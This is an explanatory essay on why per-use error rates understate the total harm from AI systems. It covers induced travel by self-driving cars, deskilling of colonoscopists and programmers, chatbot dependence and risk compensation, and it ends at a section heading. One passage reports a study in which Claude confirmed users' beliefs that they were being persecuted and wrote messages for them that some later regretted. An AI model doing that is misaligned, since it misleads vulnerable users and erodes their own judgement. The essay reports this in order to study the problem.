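A privately owned self-driving car might change travel more than a robotaxi does, because its owner could send it on errands and would pay no fare. *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment* (Harb, Malik and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on how people would use such a car. The researchers gave 43 households in the Sacramento region a personal chauffeur for one or two weeks. The chauffeur stood in for the self-driving software, and the households could send the car out with only the chauffeur in it.

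The households' vehicle miles rose by 60 per cent on average, and over half of the increase came from trips with only the chauffeur in the car. The number of trips rose by 25 per cent. Mileage increased most in households whose members had difficulty getting around and in those that had depended less on cars. It increased least in families with children and households that already drove a lot.

This evidence is useful because it records what people did, whereas a survey would have recorded what they expected to do. But 43 households is a small sample, and they had a chauffeur for only a week or two. Some people may have saved up errands for that period, or sent the car out more often because it was a novelty. Others may have been shy about asking a human driver to make unnecessary trips late at night. The experiment was also too short to detect slower changes, such as people moving further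 from work because the commute had become bearable. So 60 per cent could overstate or understate the effect of a permanent change.

If people drove 60 per cent more and had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile, as Waymo did, the total would be 0.18 × 1.6 = 0.29 of its previous level, or 71 per cent fewer injury crashes. This assumes that a household's own car would be as safe as a Waymo and would do all of the household's driving, that each extra mile would be as risky as the existing ones, and that the added traffic would not make anyone else more likely to crash. It also assumes that the whole population would behave like the 43 households. With 60 per cent more driving, total crashes would fall only if the rate per mile fell by more than 37.5 per cent. The IIHS found that Waymo had 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds in San Francisco. With that reduction, total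 crashes would rise by 4 per cent, though many of them would only damage property.

Forecasts for whole cities are much lower. Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly, civil engineers at the University of Texas at Arlington, combined existing estimates and found an average increase of 5.95 per cent in vehicle miles, according to Lopez (2026), in *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag*. The average was 5.3 per cent for shared vehicles and 6.9 per cent for private ones. Any system at least 6 per cent safer than human drivers would more than offset the 5.95 per cent increase. But Nordqvist (2026), in *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic*, points out that this figure summarises 195 research estimates from 26 articles and is not a measured increase.

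Riggs (2026), in *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, goes further and argues that the studies' method inflates their results. Most are simulations or use travel surveys from before ride-hailing was common. They typically assume that time spent in a self-driving car is less of a burden than time spent driving, and the extra travel they calculate follows from that assumption. Riggs wants forecasters to use data from working fleets, and notes that the share of Waymo's miles driven without a passenger has fallen from about 63 to 44 per cent since 2023. The criticism of the forecasts is fair, but the falling share does not show that induced use is small, because it measures how efficiently the cars move between passengers, not how many of the passengers' trips are new.

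YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) used e-mailed receipts to follow Uber customers in Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Those who started using Waymo in the second half of 2025 averaged 22.8 ride-hail trips in the first half of that year and 25.3 in the first half of 2026, counting Uber, Lyft and Waymo together. Over the same period, the average for customers in the same cities who never tried Waymo fell from 12.9 to 11.4. If the Waymo users would otherwise have cut back at the same rate, they took about 26 per cent more trips than they would have without Waymo.

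That assumption is doubtful. There were only 268 riders, who were unusually heavy users to begin with and chose to try Waymo. A new job across town, for example, could lead someone both to start using Waymo and to take more rides. An extra ride also may not add a car journey, because it may replace a trip in the rider's own car.

### What people switch from

A trip's effect on total harm is the risk of the new way of travelling minus the risk of the old one. If a human-driven car has a risk of 1 per mile, a robotaxi 0.18 and a train 0.05 (the train figure is invented), moving one mile from car to robotaxi removes 0.82, while moving one mile from train to robotaxi adds 0.13. Each car mile replaced would make up for about six train miles. If the robotaxi were only 10 per cent safer than a human driver, replacing a car mile would remove 0.1 and replacing a train mile would add 0.85, so it would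 take more than eight car miles to make up for one train mile.

The net effect on safety is harder to determine when people take a robotaxi instead of walking or cycling. They are usually safer in the car, but the car adds a danger to people still on foot. The benefit is clearer when someone would otherwise have driven home drunk. The robotaxi then replaces a trip far more dangerous than average, so it reduces harm by more than the formula implies.

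The chauffeured households in Sacramento cut their public transport trips by 70 per cent, ride-hailing by 55 per cent, cycling by 38 per cent and walking by 10 per cent. Ride-hailing had already drawn people from the safer modes. Streetsblog California's *Half of Uber, Lyft Trips Replace More Sustainable Options* (2024) describes research at the University of California, Davis, based on surveys from 2018 and 2019. The research found that 47 per cent of Uber and Lyft trips in the state's big cities replaced a trip by public transport, carpool, bicycle or foot, and that almost 6 per cent would not otherwise have happened.

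If Waymo's passengers had the same habits, only about 47 per cent of passenger miles would replace miles driven alone or by taxi. With empty miles included, the fleet would drive about 4 miles for every human-driven mile it replaced. Because Waymo's injury crash rate per mile is 82 per cent lower than that of human drivers, injury crashes would be 0.18 × 4, or roughly 70 per cent of what they had been, a reduction of only about 30 per cent. This calculation assumes that all trips are the same length and that the abandoned train, bus, bicycle and carpool trips had no crashes at all, which is too strict. On the same assumptions, a fleet that was 70 per cent safer per mile than human drivers, which most people would consider excellent, would produce more injury crashes than before.

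### Deaths per mile and deaths per person

This is the main reason Koopman prefers to count deaths per head of population. The two measures are linked by how much people travel:

deaths per person = deaths per mile × miles per person

Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* cites official figures of 39,254 US road deaths in 2024, or 1.19 per 100 million miles. With a population of roughly 340 million, that is about 9,700 miles driven per person and 11.5 deaths per 100,000 people. If self-driving cars cut the death rate per mile by 10 per cent and Americans drove 20 per cent more, deaths per 100 million miles would fall to 1.07, but deaths per 100,000 people would rise to 12.5.

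Total harm has risen before while harm per use fell. American road deaths per mile fell for most of the twentieth century, yet the number of deaths kept reaching new highs until 1973, as driving and the population grew. Litman also notes that the United States has both the highest road death rate per person and the highest mileage per person among comparable countries. That is a correlation across a dozen countries, but mileage is very likely part of the explanation.

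In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman makes harm per person one of several conditions that a self-driving fleet should meet. Cheap rides increase the demand for road miles and draw passengers from public transport, which is safer per passenger-mile than cars. He is also concerned that losing those passengers could bankrupt the safer services and put people who never wanted a robotaxi on the road as well, an effect that the fleet's crash rate would not measure.

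A reader commented on the essay that passengers switching from safer modes of transport should count against robotaxis, but that trips people could not make before have value that must be weighed against the added risk. The reader argued that society would similarly be right not to impose a strictly enforced 40 mph limit on interstate highways, even though it could prevent many crashes.

Deaths per person would fall if everyone stayed at home, so a drop in that figure could mean that transport has become safer or just less useful. Deaths per person is the right number for estimating how many people will die, but someone deciding whether to allow the fleet also needs to know what the extra miles were for.

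### Gallbladder surgery in Maryland

The same problem arose in medicine when surgeons began, around 1989, to remove gallbladders by keyhole (laparoscopic) surgery instead of opening the abdomen. *Surgical rates and operative mortality for open and laparoscopic cholecystectomy in Maryland* (1994) used the discharge records of all 54 acute care hospitals in the state. Deaths per operation, counting both methods together, fell by a third, from 0.84 per cent in 1989 to 0.56 per cent in 1992. Over the same period, the rate of operations rose by 28 per cent, from 1.69 to 2.17 a year per 1,000 residents. The total number of deaths did not change significantly, which the paper attributes to the extra operations.

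Under the break-even formula, operations would have had to rise by 50 per cent to cancel a one-third fall in mortality. They rose by 28 per cent, so total deaths per resident should have fallen by about 14 per cent. In a state of nearly 5 million people, that is a drop from roughly 66 deaths a year to 60, allowing for population growth, and chance alone could easily change the yearly total by 6. The extra operations therefore offset more than half of the expected benefit, and the data were too few to show whether the rest was real. Deaths may still have fallen, even though the reported result was "no significant change".

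The patients also changed. Those who had keyhole surgery were younger and less likely to have an acutely inflamed gallbladder than those who had open surgery. Adding healthier patients lowers the average death rate even if the operation is no safer for anyone. In the extreme case, where the original patients still died at a rate of 0.84 per cent and none of the additional patients died, the overall rate would have fallen to 0.66 per cent, which could account for about two-thirds of the improvement. Keyhole patients did have much lower odds of dying after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, so the technique probably was safer, but the researchers could adjust only for differences in the hospital records.

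The same thing can happen with an AI system. If a medical chatbot becomes popular and people start asking it about trivial complaints, its rate of dangerous answers will fall even if its answers to seriously ill people don't improve.

Counting surgical deaths also leaves out the later emergencies that an operation can prevent. In Ontario, the rate of planned gallbladder operations rose by about 35 per cent after keyhole surgery arrived in 1991. Severe gallstone disease then fell by 10 per cent, entirely because acute inflammation of the gallbladder became 18 per cent less common. Admissions for acute diverticulitis, an abdominal emergency that gallbladder surgery can't prevent, showed no similar change, so a general shift in how hospitals admitted patients is unlikely to explain the fall.

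For every 100,000 adults, Ontario had about 60 more planned operations a year and about 14 fewer admissions for severe gallstone disease, or between four and five extra operations for each emergency avoided. If the extra operations were as deadly as the average one in Maryland in 1992, they would have killed about one adult in 300,000 each year. They would still have prevented more deaths than they caused if more than 2.4 per cent of the avoided emergencies would have been fatal. The threshold is probably lower, since planned surgery on fairly healthy people is safer than the average operation. The extra operations also spared patients painful attacks, a benefit that counting deaths leaves out.

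Whether extra use is worthwhile depends on its own benefits and harms. People can be better off even when total harm rises, if the added uses do more good than harm. But the added uses are often less valuable than the original ones, because the people who needed the service most were already getting it. Geary and Danks make this point about AI that diagnoses disease, where wider access also means more false alarms, especially among people at low risk.

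In an invented example, doctors test 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 have a disease, and wrongly alarm 10 per cent of the healthy ones, or 900 people. An AI system halves that error rate. Because it is cheap, clinics use it on the same patients and on 40,000 others, of whom only 200 are ill. The number of false alarms rises from 900 to 2,440. If the system finds 90 per cent of real cases, the wider testing detects 180 people who would otherwise not have been tested, but it also produces 1,990 false alarms, or 11 for each case found. Among the original patients, the system produces one false alarm for every two cases found. Whether the wider testing is worthwhile depends on how much early treatment helps and on what a false alarm leads to, which could range from mild worry to a needless operation.

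### Lawsuits without a lawyer

American courts provide the clearest recent measurement of growth in an activity that AI makes easier. A person who sues without a lawyer has to write a complaint, a formal document that is difficult for a layperson but that a chatbot can draft in minutes. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) examined about 2.8 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions, from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The average number of cases brought by people without a lawyer rose from 4,152 to 6,423 a quarter, an increase of 54.7 per cent. Their share of all cases had been growing by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, and then began to grow by about 3 points a year.

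Some of these cases might have been filed anyway. Cases filed by lawyers fell by about 1,000 a quarter, so some plaintiffs may have used a chatbot instead of a lawyer. Cohen-Sasson found no clear sign of this. Civil rights cases rose both with and without lawyers. In the other category he studied closely, lawyers' filings began to fall before ChatGPT was released.

The timing suggests, but does not prove, that AI contributed. Cohen-Sasson also looked for signs of AI drafting in complaints from these two categories, using complaints from before ChatGPT to set the threshold. After subtracting the rate of false matches in the earlier complaints, he flagged 13.9 per cent of the recent complaints that did not use a court's standard form. The increase in filings amounts to about 35 per cent of all current cases without a lawyer. The two percentages cover different sets of cases, but the gap between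 them could reflect AI use that the method missed, other causes, or both.

Courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of the flagged complaints, compared with 53.6 per cent of the others. The flagged complaints cited far more legal authorities, which made them look more professional, but they were no more likely to win. The chatbot may not have made them worse, because people with weak claims, whom a lawyer would have turned away, may be the most likely to ask a chatbot for help.

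Judging AI per use means checking whether a complaint written with AI contains fewer mistakes than one the same person would have written alone. It may well contain fewer, but the courts would still have thousands more complaints to read. AI also helps plaintiffs with a good claim who could not have brought it before. There may be many of them, since the flagged complaints came disproportionately from people with no earlier case in the sample. We can't judge the overall effect from the win rate, because someone who would never have sued without the chatbot gains from winning even if their chances are no better than anyone else's.

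## How regular use changes the user: lost skills and dependence

A system that makes an activity easier can change both how much of it people do and how well they do it alone. When a system takes over a task, people practise it less and lose skill, which is called deskilling. This does little harm while the system works, but it matters when the system is unavailable or makes a mistake that the user is supposed to catch.

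### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process partly because they consider human operators unreliable, but they leave the operators the tasks they couldn't automate, which often include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Operators then need manual skill to control the process and cognitive skill to work out what went wrong. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing back and forth. Because physical skills deteriorate without use, an expert who has spent years watching a screen may control the plant like a novice. Operators also tend to take over when something unusual is happening, which requires more skill than normal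 operation.

Bainbridge expected the next generation of operators to have a bigger problem because, unlike the people who watched over the first automatic plants, they would not have learned the work by doing it by hand. She also suggested that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators hardly ever get to practise.

Skill loss can stay hidden for a long time. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who researches information systems at Hanken, a business school in Finland. He studied accountants who had relied on an automated accounting system, one without AI, for more than a decade. Once they no longer had it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This single case doesn't show how common such losses are, but a per-use record of the system's errors would not have revealed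 the loss while the accountants were still using it.

### Colonoscopies in Poland

The most discussed evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Doctors' work is usually measured by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

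*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The clinics then used the tool on some days and not on others, so the same doctors kept doing examinations without it. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4 per cent) in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) in the three months after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

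Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that doctors may have found growths less often because they were rushed or tired. He also questioned whether someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and said the doctors might just have changed their habits.

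The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, and more of them were men, which raises it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the effect remained. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remained. She also points out that the study has no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while removing the scope. Doctors who rushed this inspection would find fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill.

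The fall was also uneven. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the fourteen men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4, a drop small enough to be chance. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients in the second period, and the five women account for roughly two-thirds of those. Rates fell furthest at the clinics where they had been highest, which often happens when the earlier rates were high partly by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, and these are the adenomas most likely to become cancer.

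The results with AI are harder to explain. In the second period, doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations (186 of 734), a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Deskilling could explain this only if it also affected examinations in which the AI was running. It could have done so because the AI can mark only what the camera shows, and a doctor who relies on it to point things out may move the camera less thoroughly. But a busier schedule or a different mix of patients could also have lowered both rates. A comparison group of similar clinics that never adopted the tool would have helped distinguish these explanations.

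If the deskilling is real, it also distorts per-use comparisons. Within the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas 13 per cent more often than doctors working without it, although the difference could be due to chance. But they found adenomas 11 per cent less often than the same doctors had before the tool arrived. A system can therefore look good against a human baseline measured after deployment because it has made people worse. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may have exaggerated the benefit in randomised trials of these tools. Zhou finds the idea hard to support without checking whether the unaided doctors in each trial had previously been using AI.

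### Later colonoscopy studies

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no loss of skill in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Among the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI and was 36.3 per cent afterwards. That final figure was not significantly different from the first after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

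For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding such a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the original odds, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. However, the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors still used it on some days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the tool is removed. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

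A Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years is a closer match to the Polish arrangement. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 4,712 matched patients and found that detection without AI did not decline. The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) disputes the reassuring reading because doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI than with it. It suggests that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. However, a doctor is unlikely to overlook half of all invasive cancers, so the two groups of patients may not have been as alike as the matching suggests.

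Evidence on trainees is thin. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it, but the study covered only six people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, and three of the researchers who ran that study have called it "hypothesis-generating". A temporary drop in performance on days without AI remains plausible, but there is little sign so far of a lasting loss of skill among experienced colonoscopists.

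### Learning with an AI assistant

Beginners face a different risk, because they have no skill to fall back on. In *AI made me a better doctor*, a 2026 article in The Straits Times, the physician Rachael Bedard writes that she is confident in her own mastery but anxious about her students. Researchers can test this worry more easily than the loss of an old skill, since they can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI.

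*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment conducted for the AI company Anthropic. The participants were 52 software engineers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could consult an AI assistant that would write a complete solution if asked. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI on the concepts they had just used.

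The engineers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and those without it 67 per cent, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 marks out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors while they worked and had to fix them.

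They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
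| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The first three groups averaged about 33 per cent and the last three about 69 per cent, weighted by group size, so the people who used AI to understand the work did roughly as well as those who had no AI. But the groups were tiny, and the engineers chose how to use the assistant. A curious or capable person may both ask for explanations and do well on a quiz, so the results don't prove that the others would have scored higher by asking better questions.

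The trial measured what people learned in an hour, using a quiz immediately afterwards, so it provides little evidence about an engineer's skills after a year. It also used a chat assistant that responds only when asked and is based on GPT-4o, an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when using coding agents, which need fewer instructions and give the user less reason to think about the task.

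Weak debugging skills affect safety when people have to check what an AI system writes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system makes 5 harmful mistakes in every 100 changes to a program and reviewers catch 80 per cent of them, so one gets through. If a less practised generation of reviewers catches only 50 per cent, 2.5 mistakes get through, even though the system is as good as before. The system would have to make 60 per cent fewer mistakes to make up for the weaker checking.

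Other trials disagree about the direction of the effect. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several, including a set with 1,222 participants in total. In those trials, AI help improved people's work at the time but lowered their later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, instead found that students who could use AI while studying scored about 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test without it, and part of the gain remained a week later. Excluding students who broke the test rules still left a gain of between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations.

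The same division between explanations and answers appears within the study by Contractor and Reyes. Students who had the AI explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their advantage once they could no longer use it. The effect of AI on learning therefore probably depends on what people ask it to do. Employers who reward speed will push their staff towards asking for answers rather than explanations.

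Good work done with AI is a poor guide to what someone can do alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found, in an experiment with logic puzzles, that people's performance with AI help was an overestimate of how well they did without it afterwards. Those who had asked for help went on to solve 3.42 puzzle items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85 per cent of students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own program straight afterwards, compared with 48 per cent of those who had used it. Some of that gap is to be expected, since some of the AI users had not written the lines themselves and, on one task, the group had spent only about half as long working.

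### Availability and average performance

Deskilling lowers performance when the system is absent, while the system itself may raise performance when it is present. The balance depends on how often people have it. If a system is available for a fraction *a* of the time, then

average performance = *a* × assisted + (1 − *a*) × unassisted after deskilling

The average matches the level before the system arrived when

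*a* = (old unassisted − new unassisted) / (assisted − new unassisted)

In the Polish clinics, the unassisted rate was 28.4 per cent before the AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. A reasonable assumption is that doctors with AI found adenomas in about 34 per cent of examinations, because a randomised trial of the same device found a relative improvement of about 20 per cent, and 28.4 × 1.2 is about 34. The break-even availability is then (28.4 − 22.4) / (34 − 22.4), or about 52 per cent. Clinics that had the AI less often than that would find fewer adenomas than if they had never bought it.

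At the assisted rate the clinics actually recorded, 25.3 per cent, there is no break-even point, because even a doctor who always had the AI would find less than they did before.

| Time with AI available | Average if the assisted rate is 34% (assumed) | Average if it is 25.3% (recorded) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28.2% | 23.9% |
| 80% | 31.7% | 24.7% |
| 95% | 33.4% | 25.2% |
| 100% | 34.0% | 25.3% |
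| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.4% |

The two columns differ in which rate they assume the AI improves. Adding 20 per cent to the doctors' original rate of 28.4 per cent gives 34 per cent. Adding 20 per cent to their later rate of 22.4 per cent gives 26.9 per cent, which is still below the original rate. So whether the tool is worth having depends largely on whether its users also search less carefully while it is on. The recorded rate suggests that they do, unless the busy clinics or the different patients lowered it.

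The formula also treats the unassisted rate as fixed. The Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI in the second period. Doctors who had AI 95 per cent of the time would get much less practice, and their unassisted rate might fall further. If it fell to 15 per cent, the average in the assumed case would drop only from 33.4 to 33.1 per cent, but a patient examined while the system was down would have about half the chance of a find that they would have had before AI. Bainbridge made this point about reliable systems, where rarer failures affect the average less but people cope worse with each one.

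### When a lost skill stops mattering

Some skills are no longer worth keeping. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that young colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen and fix it if something went wrong. He says the technology then improved until surgeons could handle many of those complications without opening the patient up. He expects medicine to find similar solutions for AI if people work towards them.

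His argument holds when the new method is reliable, when there is a fallback for the cases it can't handle, and when nobody needs the old skill to check its work. Phone directions come close to meeting these conditions for most drivers, who can see that they have reached the right place and can ask someone if the battery dies. In Chehade's example, better keyhole techniques became the fallback, and his argument covers only the complications that surgeons can now treat that way. Patients with other complications still need someone who can perform open surgery, though not necessarily the same surgeon.

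Colonoscopy with AI does not meet these conditions. The doctor still moves the camera, decides whether a marked spot is an adenoma, and has to notice adenomas that the AI misses. It is even clearer that the software engineers' work does not meet them, because their employers want them to find mistakes in code written by AI, and debugging was the skill they learned least well.

In a letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation", because a doctor who puts less effort into scanning each frame can put more into reaching hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to remove. In their view this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or misleading. They want hospitals to record performance with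 and without AI separately and to schedule regular practice with it turned off. Both ideas are sensible, although if the tool works, some patients would get a less thorough examination during that practice unless it took place in a simulator. The separate records would also show whether doctors had lost skill, which is what a withdrawal test is meant to find out.

### Dependence on chatbots

People can keep a skill and still come to depend on an AI system if they no longer feel able to act without it. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, told the meeting where Chehade spoke that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". People can also come to depend on chatbots for company, comfort and decisions about their own lives, where there is no detection rate to measure.

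The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week randomised trial of these effects, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day and randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or their own choice). The participants sent more than 300,000 messages in total.

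People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, socialised less with other people and were more emotionally dependent on it. However, the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. They did assign voice or text and the type of conversation, and these had mixed effects. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less dependent.

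Every group in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial compares ways of using one and can't show whether people would have been better off without it. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by De Freitas and colleagues, reports experiments that compared chatbots with other activities. Talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching videos. The two sets of results are compatible, because a chatbot could relieve loneliness for an evening and still leave someone with fewer friends after a year of regular use. Neither study lasted long enough to test that.

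Anthropic looked for a broader kind of dependence among users of its chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used AI models to grade 1.5 million conversations for "disempowerment potential", meaning the risk that the user would form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their own values. They found severe potential for false beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. They found milder potential in roughly 1 in 50 to 1 in 70.

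In some of the severe cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, which users appear to have sent word for word, and some users later regretted it. The rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and they rose over the period studied. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential, so a company that judged its chatbot by customer satisfaction could make the problem worse.

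These rates measure potential harm, as judged by a model reading the text. The researchers usually couldn't see what the user did next. The rates will include some conversations that did no damage and leave out some that looked ordinary but led to harm.

### Harm that builds up in one person

A rate per conversation is also hard to translate into a risk per person. Someone who has five conversations a day has about 1,800 a year. At a rate of 1 in 1,300, about 1.4 of those would have severe potential for false beliefs. If such conversations occurred at random, about three-quarters of people who talk this often would have at least one within a year.

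Severe conversations probably don't fall on users at random. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. If 1,000 people each have 1,300 conversations in a year, and 1,000 of those 1.3 million conversations are severe, the rate is 1 in 1,300 whether everyone has one severe conversation or 20 people have 50 each. Most people would probably shrug off a single severe conversation, but the 20 would hear their delusions confirmed about once a week.

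Some harm comes from repeated use of a chatbot, even when every answer is good. A man who asks a chatbot for advice every evening instead of ringing his sister may get 365 sensible and kind answers in a year. Someone who checked each answer for errors would find none. If he and his sister no longer speak by the end of the year, the harm comes from the number of conversations he had with the chatbot and from the calls they replaced.

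The share of conversations that are harmful can fall even as a person becomes more dependent on AI. If someone has four times as many conversations and the harmful share halves, that person has twice as many harmful conversations. To detect this, researchers need to follow the same people over time, count harm per person, and measure things the chat log doesn't contain, such as how often those people see their friends.

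### Risk compensation

Users may also change their behaviour because they feel protected. Researchers call this risk compensation, and most of the evidence for it comes from cars. The economist Sam Peltzman (1975) argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* that American rules on seat belts and other safety equipment had not reduced road deaths overall. He thought the equipment saved people inside cars but led drivers to take more risks, which killed more pedestrians.

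The arithmetic resembles that of induced use, except that people take more risk per mile instead of driving more miles. Suppose a region has 100 deaths a year among people in cars and 20 among pedestrians. A new device halves a car occupant's chance of dying in a crash, and drivers respond by having 10 per cent more crashes of every kind. Deaths in cars fall to 55 and pedestrian deaths rise to 22, so the total falls from 120 to 77. Crashes would have to rise by about 71 per cent to cancel the benefit. Any increase in crashes leaves pedestrians worse off, because the device doesn't protect them.

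Later evidence does not support the claim that more careless driving cancels out the benefit of seat belts. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states and found that wearing seat belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the road safety regulator had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly.

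Anti-lock brakes are better evidence for the theory. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) studied a Munich taxi company that had fitted them to some of its cabs. Those cabs had about as many accidents as the others, and their drivers braked and accelerated harder. Seat belts mostly didn't change how people drove, perhaps because a driver can feel better brakes at every stop but notices no benefit from a seat belt until there is a crash. An AI tool that visibly catches mistakes every day is more like the brakes than the seat belt.

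Some direct evidence of this comes from computer-aided detection. In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection?* (2020), Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman had volunteers look for signs of cancer in artificial mammograms. When the volunteers knew that the computer would later mark suspicious areas, they searched less of each image before the marks appeared. They were no worse at finding the signs that the computer failed to mark, so the less thorough search did no measurable harm in this experiment. However, the volunteers were not radiologists, and nobody's health depended on the result.

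Risk compensation alone would not explain the fall in the detection rate in Poland. Doctors who relax because the AI is on should be more careful on days when they know it is off, but their detection rate on those days fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. A habit carried over from the days with AI, a real loss of skill or the clinics' heavier workload would fit that result better.

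## When many users share the same errors

Induced use and deskilling change the total number of errors, but harm also depends on whether the errors happen at the same time. *Correlated errors* are errors that occur together because many users rely on the same or similar models. They can do far more damage than scattered errors, even when the per-use error rate is the same. For example, a hundred cars running the same software can make the same mistake on the same evening, while a hundred drivers who each make a mistake on a different day cause a hundred small problems.

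### How far the number of errors can vary

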